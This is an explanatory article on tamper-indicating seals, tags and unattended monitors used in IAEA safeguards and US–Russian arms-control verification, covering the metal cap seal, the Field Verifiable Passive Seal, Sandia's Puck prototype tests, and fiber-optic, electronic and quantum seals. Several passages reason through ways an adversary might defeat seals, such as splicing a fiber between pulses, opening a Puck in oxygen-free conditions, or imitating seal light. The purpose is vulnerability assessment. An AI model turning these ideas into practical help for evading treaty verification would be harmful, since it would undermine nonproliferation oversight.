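# Tamper-indicating seals, tags and unattended monitoring equipment in treaty verification

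## What seals, tags and unattended monitors are meant to show

Tamper-indicating seals, tags and unattended monitors are devices that treaty inspectors leave at a site to record what happens there between visits. Inspectors have relied on them since the 1960s, mostly to check that civilian nuclear material stays out of weapons. Later they also used them to check that the United States and the Soviet Union kept to agreed limits on missiles. The devices exist largely because no inspectorate can afford to post someone beside every container day and night.

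Take one container. An inspector arrives at a nuclear store and measures a steel drum of uranium powder. Weighing the drum and reading the radiation it gives off fixes the amount of uranium to within a few per cent. The inspector closes the lid, threads a wire through it, joins the ends of the wire inside a small numbered metal seal, writes down the number and leaves. Three months later the inspector comes back. A drum is standing in the same place with a seal on it, and someone has to decide whether the old measurement still counts. It counts only if all of the following hold:

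- Nobody opened the drum.
- The seal is the one the inspector attached, not a copy.
- The drum is the one the inspector measured, not a lookalike that now carries the genuine seal.
- The walls, welds and base are intact, so nobody cut through the side and repaired it.
- The records are true: the seal number, the reference images and the original measurement are what the inspector filed.

*Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011), published by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), requires inspectors to examine the container, the wire and the seal before concluding that the seal has worked. A thorough check also covers the container's whole surface, including the welded joints and the underside, because a seal on the lid won't show that someone has cut a hole elsewhere. The IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) gives the example of a seal that joins a spent-fuel container to an immovable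 object, so that nobody has to lift the container to check its base.

The same glossary lists ways in which a state might hide a diversion of material, and they closely match the conditions. The state could tamper with seals and cameras, falsify records, replace real items with dummies, or borrow material from another facility during the inspection. Records therefore need protection as much as physical items do. Johnston, Timmons and Warner (2007), in *Protecting Nuclear Safeguards Monitoring Data from Tampering*, argued that seals and standard encryption together do not protect monitoring data well enough against a state's electronic and physical attacks, and proposed a different cipher.

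A broken seal does not prove theft, because staff sometimes break seals by accident or in an emergency. According to the IAEA glossary, an anomaly in a seal or camera record does not necessarily mean that material is missing. To find out, the inspector measures the material again. This is inconvenient for a drum of powder, but it may be barely feasible for a thick-walled cask of spent reactor fuel that the operator has no plans to open. Richter points out in *Containment and Surveillance* that much of the world's nuclear material is now in such casks or inside heavily shielded piping, whereas the legal texts that gave seals and cameras only a supporting role were written when inspectors could still reach most of it. Where access is hard, the IAEA often covers the same route with two devices that work independently and fail in different ways, such as a seal and a camera.

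A seal cannot correct a bad first measurement. If inspectors failed to detect a decoy in the drum on their first visit, an intact seal later indicates only that the decoy is still there.

### Locks, seals and tags

Unlike a lock, which resists entry, a seal records that entry took place, and someone must inspect it, by eye or electronically, for that record to be useful. Johnston and Garcia, in *Analyzing Vulnerability Results for Tags and Tamper-Indicating Seals*, found that even security professionals often confuse seals with locks. Their team at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, spent years trying to defeat tags and seals. Wire cutters can cut through the wire of a seal on a drum in seconds, which is not a defect as long as nobody can hide the cut. IAEA seals provide no physical protection and were not designed to provide any.

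A seal also differs from a burglar alarm. LANL's presentation *New Approaches to Tamper and Intrusion Detection for Safeguards and Transport Security* distinguishes intrusion detection, which is immediate, from tamper detection, which comes after the fact. How much the two differ depends on the type of seal. A passive seal needs no power while attached and reveals tampering only when an inspector checks it. An active seal has its own power, checks itself continuously, and in some installations can transmit its record to the inspectorate.

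A tag identifies one object. Johnston and Garcia's everyday example is a car's license plate, which a thief can copy or unscrew and put on another car. Moving a tag to another object without damage or detection is called "lifting" it. Tags and seals depend on each other. A security tag has to show tampering, because a tag that can be lifted identifies nothing. Each seal needs a unique identifier, which may be anything from a serial number to a random pattern of scratches, because otherwise someone could replace it with a duplicate.

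Defeating a seal means opening it and then closing or replacing it without detection, and defeating a tag means copying or lifting it without detection. Someone who cuts a seal and leaves it cut has not defeated it. Defeat therefore depends on the inspector as well as the hardware, and Johnston and Garcia describe defeating a seal as mainly a matter of fooling people. They accordingly stress the use protocol, which covers everything done with a seal from purchase to disposal, including storage, installation, inspection, record keeping and training. Even an excellent seal gives little assurance if spares lie in an open drawer at the site or if the inspector never checks its number against the file.

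An inspector can pass a seal that someone has tampered with (a false accept) or report tampering where there was none (a false reject). A fresh scratch on the drum's wire, for example, might come from rough handling or from an attack, and the inspector needs a threshold for deciding. A stricter threshold catches more attacks but also leads to more accusations against innocent hosts. Johnston and Garcia consider the two errors about equally undesirable in most applications, except where the goods are cheap enough to throw away or later forensic work can settle the doubt. In nuclear safeguards, inspectors settle it by re-measurement when possible. Without re-measurement, a false reject leaves an accusation against a state that nobody can easily confirm or withdraw.

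Inspectors use seals, enclosures and cameras to supplement the measurement and accounting of nuclear material, and call these measures containment and surveillance. Containment, in the strict sense, is the structure itself (a wall, a vessel, a locked room) that keeps items from moving unnoticed. Surveillance is observation by a person or a recording device. Unattended monitoring systems also take measurements, such as counts of neutrons or gamma rays, for long periods with no inspector present. All of these measures serve continuity of knowledge, an unbroken basis for believing that an item verified earlier is still the same, unaltered and in place. They can also keep material in place before anyone has measured it, so that the inspector later measures what was there at the start.

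### Host and inspector

In ordinary security, a building's owner puts up cameras to catch intruders. In treaty monitoring, the party that might cheat is the host, whose site is being monitored and who owns the building, the material and the wall the camera hangs on. Johnston and Maerli (2003), in *International vs. Domestic Nuclear Safeguards*, described how this changes the threat. Domestic security systems mostly have to deal with individuals and small groups, while the possible adversary in treaty monitoring is a state that can employ experts in covert entry, electronics and encryption. Employees who helped the state cheat would be acting loyally, and the host may have long, unsupervised access to the equipment. For these reasons, Johnston and Maerli objected to the practice of monitoring treaties with barely modified domestic security devices.

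Even an honest host has concerns about foreign equipment. The host is responsible for safety at the site, and the equipment might interfere with operations or collect secrets. The host may therefore insist on understanding and approving every device brought onto the site. It may even refuse to let foreigners touch its containers, in which case its own staff attach the seal while the inspector watches.

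Authentication gives the inspector assurance that equipment and its data are genuine and unaltered, while certification gives the host assurance that the equipment is safe and reveals nothing beyond what the parties agreed. The IAEA applies "authentication" to the information, meaning assurance that it is genuine and came from a particular instrument. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, use the term more broadly to mean that the inspector gains confidence that the reported result reflects the true state of the item. Marleau (2015), in *Authentication Issues in Zero Knowledge Protocols*, stressed that both authentication and certification apply to the whole measurement system, not just its hardware.

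If the inspector supplies the instrument, the host has to consider whether it contains a hidden transmitter or a memory that will carry away more than the agreed result. If the host supplies it, the inspector has to consider whether a concealed switch makes the display read "yes" whatever is in the container. MacArthur and colleagues want both sides to refuse "black boxes", meaning any component or procedure that the other side does not fully understand. This helps but is not enough, because whoever was last alone with the instrument could have altered it, and both sides want the last private inspection when only one can have it.

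Their solution is to design the instrument jointly and build several copies, all of which the host certifies. The inspector then randomly picks one to use and at least one more to take home and dismantle. A host that doctors some of the copies therefore risks being caught. Suppose it doctors five out of ten, and dismantling always reveals an alteration. If the inspector takes home one copy, it will be a doctored one half the time, and the host will get a doctored copy into use without being caught in about 28 per cent of draws. The scheme itself requires seals, since both parties must keep track of the copies at every stage, and MacArthur and colleagues concede that the practicalities of random selection are not well understood.

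The conflict is sharpest when the item is secret, as a nuclear warhead is. Designers then put an information barrier around the measurement, which Tolk (2007) described as technology and procedures that keep the host's classified information from the inspector while still supporting an accurate check of the host's declaration. As MacArthur and colleagues observe, a barrier that hides everything sensitive also hides nearly everything that could confirm the declaration, so the parties have to agree on some small result to let through, such as whether a quantity exceeds a threshold. US government departments funded working groups on information barriers and authentication in 1999 and 2000, and *An Architectural Approach to Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Equipment* still describes assuring both sides at once as a continuing challenge.

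### Nuclear safeguards and bilateral treaties

Most of the evidence about these devices comes from IAEA safeguards. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, every party other than the five recognized nuclear-weapon states accepts inspection of its nuclear material in peaceful use. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards for 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 field verification activities. Each state keeps accounts of its material, inspectors count and measure to test the accounts, and seals and cameras cover the time between visits. The acceptable time between visits depends partly on the material. The IAEA estimates that a state with everything else prepared could turn plutonium metal into weapon components in seven to ten days, pure plutonium oxide in one to three weeks, and plutonium still inside irradiated fuel in one to three months. It has used these estimates to set how quickly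 inspectors need to detect a diversion. Seals cover only what the inspectors know about. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) reviewed the record and found that the older safeguards system, built around declared facilities, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones.

The other main body of experience comes from three treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia: the INF Treaty of 1987, START of 1991 and New START of 2010. Each side declared the numbers, types and locations of its treaty-limited weapons, and the other checked the declaration with satellites and on-site inspections, most of which involved only simple measurements. Because the objects were weapons, secrecy mattered more than it does at a civilian fuel plant. Inspections were also reciprocal, so a host that made them difficult could expect the same treatment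 when its own inspectors travelled, whereas a state under IAEA safeguards never inspects the IAEA. Baker found no known major failure in the verification of these three treaties. That is a good record, but we can't tell from it how much the tags or sensors contributed, because the verification systems also included satellites and presumably spies.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Design specifications describe what the builders intended, such as that a seal will survive heat and radiation or that nobody can copy its identifier. Engineers can test heat resistance in a chamber, but to test whether the identifier can be copied, they need people to try to copy it.

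In a vulnerability assessment, testers deliberately look for ways to defeat a device and propose countermeasures. Johnston (2001), in *Tamper-indicating seals for nuclear disarmament and hazardous waste management*, concluded that most seals then in use appeared highly vulnerable to simple, rapid attacks, although better seals or better use could change this. A successful attack shows that a weakness exists, but a failed attack establishes much less. Johnston and Garcia explain that assessors never know whether they have found the best attack, that time and money usually run out first, and that clients have often given them a single seal and asked for it back undamaged. Managers also often send their best inspectors to these trials, where everyone expects trickery, so an attack that fails in the laboratory might succeed on an ordinary working day.

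Years of deployment show how reliable the equipment is, including whether batteries last, cameras keep recording and wires survive handling. They are weaker evidence that it is secure, because a successful defeat leaves nothing for the inspector to find. Three decades without detected tampering are consistent with hosts having been honest or having cheated without being caught.

Joint exercises, in which teams from different states play host and inspector, test negotiability, meaning whether each side can accept equipment that the other has built or handled. The players seldom have a real motive to cheat, so exercises provide little evidence about a determined attack. Case reports cover what happens when a real host stops cooperating. The host may order cameras switched off or send the inspectors home, which ends continuity of knowledge even if every device works as designed.

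## Metal and adhesive seals: design and environmental tests

The numbered metal seal on the uranium drum is the IAEA's standard device for this job. It is a disposable copper and brass seal about the size of a coin. The IAEA adapted it in the 1960s from one the US tax authorities used. It appears in the literature as the metal cap seal, metal cup seal, CAPS or E-CAP. Inspectors put it on material containers, cabinets and the IAEA's own equipment.

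### How the metal cap seal works

The seal has three parts: a wire, a metal base and a double copper cap that snaps onto the base. Wagman (2022), in *小设备，大效用* ("Small device, big effect"), described the procedure for the IAEA's bulletin, and the IAEA's equipment handbook and news pages fill in the details:

1. Before a seal goes into the field, IAEA staff give it a number and scratch random marks into its inside surfaces by hand. Smears of solder inside the cap add to the pattern. The IAEA keeps an image of it.
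2. At the site, the inspector records the seal's number, loops a multistrand wire around whatever has to stay closed and brings the ends into the base.
3. The inspector snaps the cap onto the base, which encloses the ends of the wire.
4. On the next visit, the inspector examines the wire and the container for damage, cuts the wire and, if the item has to stay sealed, attaches a new seal.
5. The old cap, base and wire travel to IAEA headquarters in Vienna, where a laboratory monitors items returning from the field for radiation.
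6. Staff compare the scratches and solder smears inside the cap with the image from before installation.

The scratches are meant to expose counterfeits. Anyone with a workshop can stamp the right number on a new cap, but a random pattern of scratches and solder is much harder to reproduce, especially for someone who has never seen the inside of the original. The cap protects the wire's ends, because removing the loop without cutting it requires opening a seal designed for single use. Inspectors check the rest of the wire on site by eye. The IAEA evidently thought this was not enough, because in 2011 it expected to equip inspectors the following year with an eddy current probe, which induces small currents in metal and detects breaks from the way they flow. The same modernization program included laser surface authentication, which uses a machine to read a seal's microscopic surface texture.

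The seal's main advantage is that it is cheap and quick to use. Working quickly saves money and limits the inspector's exposure to radiation while attaching the seal to a container of nuclear material. The seal needs no battery and has no electronics to fail.

Most of the cost of a metal cap seal comes after it is removed, because it must be carried back to Vienna and examined. According to *Safeguarding the Future*, the IAEA's 2020 call for a better design, inspectors distribute and verify more than 15,000 of these seals a year. The IAEA's handbook describes the visual comparison as very labor-intensive.

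The identifying marks are on the inside, which also delays the detection of a fake seal. The inspector at the drum can check the number, the wire and the outside of the cap but can't confirm that the seal is genuine. If it is a good copy, the inspector attaches a new seal and leaves, and headquarters discovers the substitution only after the old one reaches Vienna. By then the new seal is on a drum whose contents nobody has checked, and someone has to go back and measure them. This delay may be tolerable for uranium powder in a civilian store, but for plutonium metal, a week between removal and laboratory check would use up most of the seven to ten days that the IAEA estimates it would take to make weapon components.

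Seals also become more vulnerable with age, and *Puck Passive Loop Seal* (White, Parada and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two reasons. An adversary has more time to plan an attack on a particular seal the longer it hangs on a container, and one who has found a weakness in a design can keep using it for as long as that design stays in service. Replacing individual seals at every inspection deals with the first problem but not the second. A state that worked out in 1990 how to open and close a metal cap without leaving a trace could have used the method for decades.

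### Adhesive tape and sample containers

For sealing jobs that last only a few hours, the IAEA has an adhesive seal code-named VOID. It is a commercial sealing tape made of a material that shows when someone has peeled it off. Pressing it back down deforms the tape in a way that an inspector can detect. The seal needs no wire or closure, and the inspector can check it on the spot.

The IAEA restricts VOID, like all adhesive seals, to temporary use of 24 hours or less. Its handbook does not explain the limit, but it probably reflects how adhesive seals age and how they can be attacked. All the evidence of tampering is in a thin film and a layer of glue, on a surface that the host can reach. Glue softens, hardens and creeps with temperature, moisture and time, so after some weeks an inspector might find a lifted corner and be unable to tell aging from tampering. A long interval also gives an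 attacker time to try ways of loosening the bond. Both problems are much smaller when the seal is used for a single night during an inspection.

Inspectors sometimes need a more exact figure than weighing and radiation readings can give, so they send a small sample to a laboratory for chemical analysis, which is typically accurate to better than one per cent. A host that could swap the sample on the way would control the result. To prevent this, the inspector seals the vial in a sample container, a plastic cartridge with a press-on cover that must be cut open to remove the vial. A random swirl pattern, formed in the plastic during molding, identifies each container. Reference images supplied with the containers go into a database, and the laboratory compares the pattern with its image when the container arrives.

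Checking the container in a laboratory adds little effort, because the sample is going to one anyway. However, the supplier provides both the container's random marks and its reference image, whereas the IAEA makes both itself for the metal cap. The check on the container is therefore only as reliable as the supplier's control over its molds, stock and image files.

### The 2020 requirements

In mid-2020 the IAEA asked companies and individuals for ideas to improve on the metal cap, with a deadline of 27 July for written proposals. It put the problem in terms of an inspector who closes a container, comes back three years later and has to know whether anyone has opened it. With the call came a draft table of about 40 requirements for a passive loop seal, meaning a passive seal that closes a loop of wire. The main aims were that inspectors should be able to:

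- verify the seal where it hangs, without removing it;
- attach it with few or no external tools;
- tell it apart from every other seal by a feature that nobody can reproduce;
- see from the seal's body, as well as its wire, that someone has tampered with it.

White and colleagues note that the many commercial loop seals do not meet the IAEA's requirements. They single out the identifier, which must be measurable by inspectors but impossible to copy, and the wire, which must be impossible to remove and replace unnoticed.

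The seal must also stay intact after a fall from 1.2 meters and after a person steps on it. It must withstand up to three years at temperatures from –50 to +150 °C, a range that White and colleagues call "somewhat far-reaching". According to the table as quoted in *Puck Passive Loop Seal* (Smartt, Corbin and colleagues, 2023), the wire must stay in the seal's body under a constant load of at least 30 kilograms.

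Testers can check these requirements with a drop rig, an oven and a set of weights, but they cannot check the identifier requirement in the same table this way.

Enders, Baird and colleagues (2021), IAEA staff who worked on the replacement, wrote in *The Process Of Developing A New Passive Seal For Safeguards Use* that the IAEA had to balance cost, security and usability. They also found it a significant challenge to replace a seal so ingrained in the culture of safeguards. They wanted the new seal to last a long time in service and to be acceptable to other parties that share equipment with the IAEA. This wish for a long service life conflicts with White and colleagues' advice to change designs periodically. Every change requires new stock, training and approvals, so an inspectorate with a fixed budget has good reason to keep a design longer than is ideal for security.

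### The Field Verifiable Passive Seal

IAEA engineers developed the replacement, the Field Verifiable Passive Seal, and the agency announced its completion in 2022. The seal is made of aluminum and polycarbonate, a tough plastic, and is no larger than a coin. Inspectors attach it without tools, and it needs no batteries or maintenance while in place. Its parts carry unique structures and patterns etched into their surfaces.

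An inspector reads the seal with a handheld device. When attaching the seal, the inspector uses dedicated software to enter its location and store reference photographs. On the next visit, the inspector reads the seal again and checks it against the reference. The device automatically records who attached and checked the seal, where and when. The IAEA used to manage this information by hand. An IAEA information security officer who worked on the project said that tampering would be immediately obvious and that the seal would not have to go back to Vienna.

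This removes the delay, so an inspector who finds a suspicious seal may be able to have the container's contents measured during the same visit. The automatic records should also reduce clerical errors, such as a mistyped number that makes a genuine seal look like a substitute.

But the new procedure also moves the decisive comparison from the IAEA's building to the host's facility. Staff in Vienna can take a metal cap apart, examine it with any instrument they choose and ask a colleague for a second opinion. Checking the new seal depends heavily on a portable reader, its software and the reference images, which also need protection against tampering. Inspectors could still send a sample of seals back to Vienna for closer study.

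The IAEA describes the etched patterns as impossible to replicate or replace without detection. That is what the designers intended, but the agency's public description includes no results from attempts to copy the patterns.

Replacement has been slow. The IAEA produced a few of the new seals for early use, planned to expand from 2023 and expects eventually to retire all of its metal caps. In August 2025, the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) described the new seal as continuing to "gradually replace" the old one, so both were in service in mid-2025, but it gave no numbers for either. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) cites an IAEA video for a total of more than 24,000 seals verified in 2025, but does not break the total down by type. The share replaced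 by 2026 is not public.

### Testing a prototype: Sandia's Puck

While the IAEA was developing its seal, engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, used the 2020 requirements as a guide for a prototype seal called the Puck. They did not aim to meet every requirement, and the IAEA does not use the Puck. The prototype is useful here because Sandia published the Puck's failures in detail.

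The Puck is a clear plastic disc, 30 millimeters across and 15 high, that turns black when air gets in. It contains L-DOPA, a colorless chemical that, in an alkaline solution, reacts with oxygen to form a dark substance similar to melanin, the pigment in skin. The team used a blender to chop up colored water beads, which are made of the absorbent material in diapers, and soaked the pieces in the solution. They then mixed the pieces with silicone, which holds them apart but lets oxygen through, so a leak anywhere eventually darkens the whole filling. The random arrangement of colored pieces is also the seal's unique identifier.

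The wire has to pass through the airtight body twice, so the shell has four soft, rubber-like plugs that the wire can pierce and that should close tightly around it. White and colleagues call these plugs the most difficult part of the design, because they have to let the wire in and keep air out. Inside, small teeth grip the wire as in a cable tie, letting it slide in but not out. The team had first planned to hold the wire with adhesive, but decided it would not carry the 30-kilogram load. If somebody pulls the wire hard enough, a plastic cone around it collapses and lets in air.

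The engineers added one component at a time. They assembled each batch in an air-free glovebox, then took it out and watched it for at least three to seven days. A Puck that blackened without being attacked counted as a false positive, which would be a false reject in the field. Most false positives appeared within two hours. One batch failed because the lid rose while the filling cured, so the team added a lock. Another batch showed that the plugs needed epoxy around them.

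The team assembled 83 Pucks for the main tests. One turned black after leaving the glovebox and four more after the engineers had inserted the wire, a failure rate of about six per cent. That would be a nuisance in a program that uses 15,000 seals a year, but not a disaster. A seal that turns black within two hours of installation will often do so while the inspector is still at the site and can replace it. When the engineers pulled wires out of working Pucks, the filling turned black as intended.

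In mechanical tests, pucks showed no damage after falls from one, two and three meters, or under forces of up to 350 pounds (about 160 kilograms) applied from the top and the side.

For the temperature test, the team kept Pucks at –30, 30, 40, 55 and 70 °C for up to four days. Every 24 hours they removed two from each temperature and drilled a 1.6-millimeter hole in one to see whether the filling still reacted. At the three lower temperatures, the Pucks looked unchanged. At 55 and 70 °C they darkened without drilling, though less than after a real leak. The drilled ones still went fully black within an hour or two. Up to 500 hours of intermittent ultraviolet light had a similar effect. These conditions are far milder than the IAEA's requirement, which extends to 150 °C and three years.

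In the radiation test, eight Pucks without wires spent 12 days in a shielded chamber with a plutonium-beryllium neutron source. Those 15 to 20 centimeters from the source, where the dose rate was about 100 millirem an hour, looked like an unexposed Puck afterwards and turned black within half an hour of drilling. Those touching the source came out almost completely black, and drilling them made no visible difference, so they could no longer show tampering.

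### Why the Pucks darkened

The darkening also happened at room temperature, but more slowly, over two to four months. To find the cause, the team built 85 more Pucks in 17 variants, five of each. Some variants had no plugs, and others had one or two pairs. The team also changed the silicone or left it out, painted clear nail polish over the plugs, and put a layer of silicone between the plugs and the beads.

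Every Puck with plugs aged significantly, and none of the changes helped much. After three to four months, some were dark enough for an inspector to mistake them for tampered seals. Only the Pucks with solid lids and no plugs still looked fresh after more than four months, but a Puck without plugs cannot hold a wire. The comparison is fairly strong evidence that the plugs caused the aging. White and colleagues suggest, more tentatively, that an ingredient in the plugs may evaporate and leave pores that let air in, since fresh plugs are soft but plugs several months old are rigid and brittle. They began looking for another rubber-like material.

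For treaty use, slow darkening is worse than the five early failures because it happens after the inspector has left. Under a strict rule, an inspector returning to the drum after three months might have to report tampering because of a bad plug. Under a relaxed rule, inspectors who have learned that dark Pucks are usually just old may also pass one that somebody has drilled.

Sandia and Oak Ridge National Laboratory, another US government laboratory, also built a version with a surface acoustic wave chip, an unpowered component that responds to a radio signal. Smartt explains in *Puck and Puck/SAW Loop Seals (Final Report)* that an inspector can read this seal's identifier from a distance and check whether its wire is intact. The seal is intended for dry stores of spent reactor fuel, where checking many sealed casks up close is slow and exposes inspectors to radiation.

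### Weather and adversaries

Environmental tests show whether a seal will still be readable when the inspector returns, which every inspectorate needs to know. Sandia's tests were clear enough to show that the Puck was not ready, but they provide hardly any evidence on whether a skilled adversary could open one undetected.

An oven test exposes every seal to the same conditions, so results from one batch allow a reasonable estimate of how the next will behave. They don't allow a similar estimate for attacks, because an attacker can study a design for months, spoil as many samples as necessary and look for the one condition that the designers did not consider. A method that works once may then work on nearly every seal of the same type, including those that passed the drop test.

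Drilling into a Puck in an ordinary room shows that the filling reacts to air. Sandia's engineers kept the same filling from blackening by handling it in an oxygen-free glovebox. An adversary who could surround an installed Puck with an oxygen-free atmosphere might therefore be able to open it without blackening the filling. They would still have to repair the shell invisibly and leave the pattern of beads undisturbed. This may be very difficult, but the drilling and oven tests do not measure how difficult.

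The metal cap has withstood half a century of heat, dust and rough handling, but this durability does not establish that it is secure. The IAEA treats security separately, and according to its 2011 handbook, an independent body looks for vulnerabilities in every sealing system the agency authorizes.

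## Fiber-optic seals, electronic seals and tamper-indicating enclosures

A metal cap seal has to go back to Vienna for its decisive check. For decades, inspectors who needed an answer on site have used seals that close a loop of optical fiber, a thin strand of glass or plastic that carries light from one end to the other, even around bends. An inspector or a small computer can test the loop by sending light through it.

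Seals that can be read in place or from a distance are most needed where access is difficult. Aymanns, Rezniczek and colleagues (2017), in *Sealing Systems in German Spent Fuel Storage Facilities*, expected Germany's on-site stores to hold more than 1,000 casks of spent reactor fuel by the end of 2027 and to keep them for several decades. The casks are about six meters high, with the seals on top. Replacing a seal there takes longer than reading it and exposes inspectors and staff to more radiation.

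### The COBRA seal

The COBRA is a passive seal whose loop is a bundle of thin plastic fibers. The inspector threads the bundle through the container's fastening and brings both ends into a small plastic body, where a blade severs some of the strands at random. When the inspector shines a light into the ends of the loop, the strands form a pattern of bright and dark spots.

Right after installation, the inspector puts the seal into a reader with a camera, which records the pattern of bright spots. On the next visit, the inspector takes a second picture and compares the two on the spot. An intruder who cut the loop would need to rejoin each strand to its own other half, because crossed strands would move the bright spots. A new COBRA seal would have a different pattern. The IAEA later added a second random pattern, made of reflective particles molded into the seal's body.

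According to Hymel's Sandia presentation *Material Sealing and Monitoring* (2014), the COBRA costs more than an ordinary loop seal, takes longer to install and is sensitive to radiation. The IAEA used about 1,200 COBRAs a year, compared with about 18,000 metal caps. Under water, it has used sealing bolts containing randomly arranged metal discs, which inspectors read with ultrasound. These bolts tolerate radiation and can last for decades.

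PNNL, a US government laboratory, measured how well the COBRA seal, its cable and its reader withstood environmental conditions, for possible use at Mayak, a Russian store for fissile material. Los Alamos tried to defeat the same candidate seals in a parallel study, whose results PNNL did not include. Russian authorities would have had to accept the test results before anyone used the seals. The Idaho National Engineering Laboratory led US vulnerability assessments of fiber-optic tags and seals. Jones's *Improving Tag/Seal Technologies* describes these assessments as a continuous part of the devices' development.

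A broken COBRA seal does not show when the break happened. If an inspector finds the seal intact in January and broken in April, the inspector has to account for the whole three months in between.

### VACOSS and EOSS

An active seal tests its loop continuously and records the time of every opening. The IAEA's first was VACOSS, the variable coding seal system. *VACOSS 3, A versatile and Tamper-Resistant Electronic Sealing System* (Bueker and Arning, 1981) presented an early version from the German research center at Jülich and the company ProCom. Inspectors could reuse it as often as they liked and potentially check it from a distance. *The Design and Quality Assurance of the VACOSS Series Production Model* (Richter, Stein and colleagues, 1988) described the production version, in which a battery-powered microprocessor monitored the fiber. *The Environmental Qualification of the VACOSS-S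 Seal* reports tests of the seal against military specifications. Its electronic reader had to meet only the requirements for everyday devices such as calculators.

According to Sandia's 2013 overview *Containment and Surveillance*, VACOSS could store up to ten fiber events. That may be enough for a cabinet opened twice a year, but a faulty connector could fill the log within hours. In 1998 the IAEA asked for a seal that could store 1,000 events, run for more than two years on its batteries and protect its data with keys of at least 128 bits.

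Germany's support program for the IAEA developed the successor, the Electronic Optical Sealing System (EOSS), with the participation of Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate. The IAEA handbook describes its main features:

- **Light pulses.** The seal sends a laser pulse around the loop about every 125 milliseconds. The fiber's light-carrying core is 9 micrometers across, roughly a tenth of the width of a human hair, and the loop can be more than a kilometer long.
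- **Event log.** The seal records the date, time and duration of every opening of the loop. It also logs disturbances of its case and the state of its own components.
- **Encrypted readout.** The seal encrypts the data it sends to the reader, and checks that commands come from an authorized user.
- **Housing.** Small switches detect the opening of the case, and a foil of fine wires covers its whole inner surface, so that a drill should break a wire.
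- **Key erasure.** If the seal detects an opening of its electronic housing, it deletes the secret numbers, or keys, that it needs for authentication and encryption.
- **Backup battery.** An internal battery with a life of about ten years keeps enough power available to erase the keys.

The seal erases its keys because an intruder who extracted them could program a second device to send messages that the reader would accept. Without the backup battery, the intruder could try to prevent erasure by disconnecting the main batteries before drilling. The main batteries are two AA cells in an outer compartment, where IAEA staff can replace them without touching the protected electronics. A fault can also trigger erasure, leaving the inspector with an unusable seal and an unexplained event.

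The handbook's list consists of design claims. Richter, Rosenstock and colleagues (2004) describe the tests new equipment must pass before the IAEA authorizes it, including exposure to heat, humidity, vibration, shocks, drops and electromagnetic interference. These tests measure whether a seal keeps working, but they do not include a skilled person trying to defeat it with a drill.

Inspectors can connect up to 32 EOSS seals in a chain and read them all through one connection. They can also link a seal to a camera. A facility operator may attach an EOSS, provided that an inspector verifies it before anyone removes it.

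### Cutting the fiber between two pulses

Suppose an intruder wants to open a door that an EOSS loop holds shut. One way is to splice in a spare length of fiber, which would give the loop enough slack for the door to open. The intruder could strip the fiber's coating and prepare the spare piece in advance. Between one pulse and the next, they would then have to:

1. cut the fiber, leaving two clean, flat ends;
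2. bring both ends against the ends of the spare piece, with the 9-micrometer cores aligned almost perfectly;
3. hold both joints steady enough for the next pulse to get through at close to its normal strength.

The intruder has an eighth of a second to do all of this. The light's travel time makes almost no difference, since a pulse covers a kilometer of fiber in about five microseconds. An ordinary splice takes a technician minutes. Once the detour works, the intruder can spend as long as necessary behind the door, but removing the detour afterwards means cutting and joining the fiber again in another gap between pulses, and an inspector who examines the cable must not notice the repair.

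The IAEA's handbook states that there is no known method for splicing the fiber in that interval. This is a reasonable inference from the steps involved, but it reflects what was known in 2011, and the handbook reports no timed attempts.

The argument also covers only splicing. Williams, Britt and Humble (2015), in *A tamper-indicating quantum seal*, note that an intruder could in principle measure the light in a conventional fiber seal, generate an exact copy and feed it to the detector. The intruder would still have to get the false light into the fiber without causing a gap, and the paper does not demonstrate the attack on an EOSS. But keeping the pulse pattern secret is not a complete defense, because the pattern travels through a cable in the host's building.

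### The quantum seal

To rule out copied light, Williams and colleagues at Oak Ridge built a laboratory prototype that uses pairs of entangled photons. Photons are single particles of light, and measurements on an entangled pair are correlated in ways that separately prepared photons cannot match. One photon travels around the loop while its partner stays in a reference fiber inside a protected enclosure. The two then meet at a beamsplitter, a partly reflecting mirror with two outputs, and detectors record where each photon leaves and how it is polarized. From many pairs, the seal estimates

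E = P(different polarizations, different outputs) − P(different polarizations, same output).

E is ideally 1 for the entangled state the prototype uses, and it always lies between −1/2 and 1/2 for photons without entanglement. An intruder cannot perfectly copy an unknown quantum state, and a replacement photon is not entangled with the partner photon in the enclosure. Replacement photons therefore lower E to 1/2 or below.

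With two 20-meter fibers, the team measured a value of about 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.04 when sampling for ten seconds. From this they calculated a chance of more than 99.99 per cent of detecting false light, with one false alarm per billion samples. They could not have counted such rare alarms directly, since a billion ten-second samples would take more than 300 years. The result also depends on the lower standard deviation. At 0.04 and the same false alarm rate, their formula gives a detection probability of only about 93 per cent per sample against the best possible unentangled imitation.

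Averaging over ten seconds creates another vulnerability. With the alarm threshold at 0.62, which is about what the quoted performance requires, the same imitation could replace the real light for roughly six seconds of a sample before the average fell below the threshold. That is almost 50 times the gap between EOSS pulses. Williams and colleagues suggest raising the threshold, which causes more false alarms, or shortening the sampling time, which makes the estimate noisier.

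The prototype is also very sensitive to changes in the loop's length. A difference of 0.3 millimeters is enough to lower E to 1/2, which helps to detect a detour. However, if one of two kilometer-long fibers became 10 °C warmer than the other, the round trip would change by about 20 millimeters, so a field version would need constant correction. The team simulated tampering by adjusting an optical component and moving a mirror, but did not attempt an actual break-in. The apparatus is still far from being a seal that an inspector could attach to a cask.

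### Shared keys and public keys

An inspector who reads an electronic seal has to authenticate its message, using either a shared key or a public key.

With a shared key, the seal and the reader hold the same secret number. The seal uses the key and the message to calculate a short code, which it attaches to the message. The reader repeats the calculation, and if anyone has altered the message, the codes don't match. In *Current Research on Containment Technologies for Verification Activities*, Smartt, Krementz and Kuhn describe the prototype Ceramic Seal, which works this way. Its code also depends on a clock and a message counter, so a host cannot pass off a recorded report of an intact seal as a new one. The EOSS also authenticates its data with a shared-key method, Triple DES, according to Sandia's 2013 overview.

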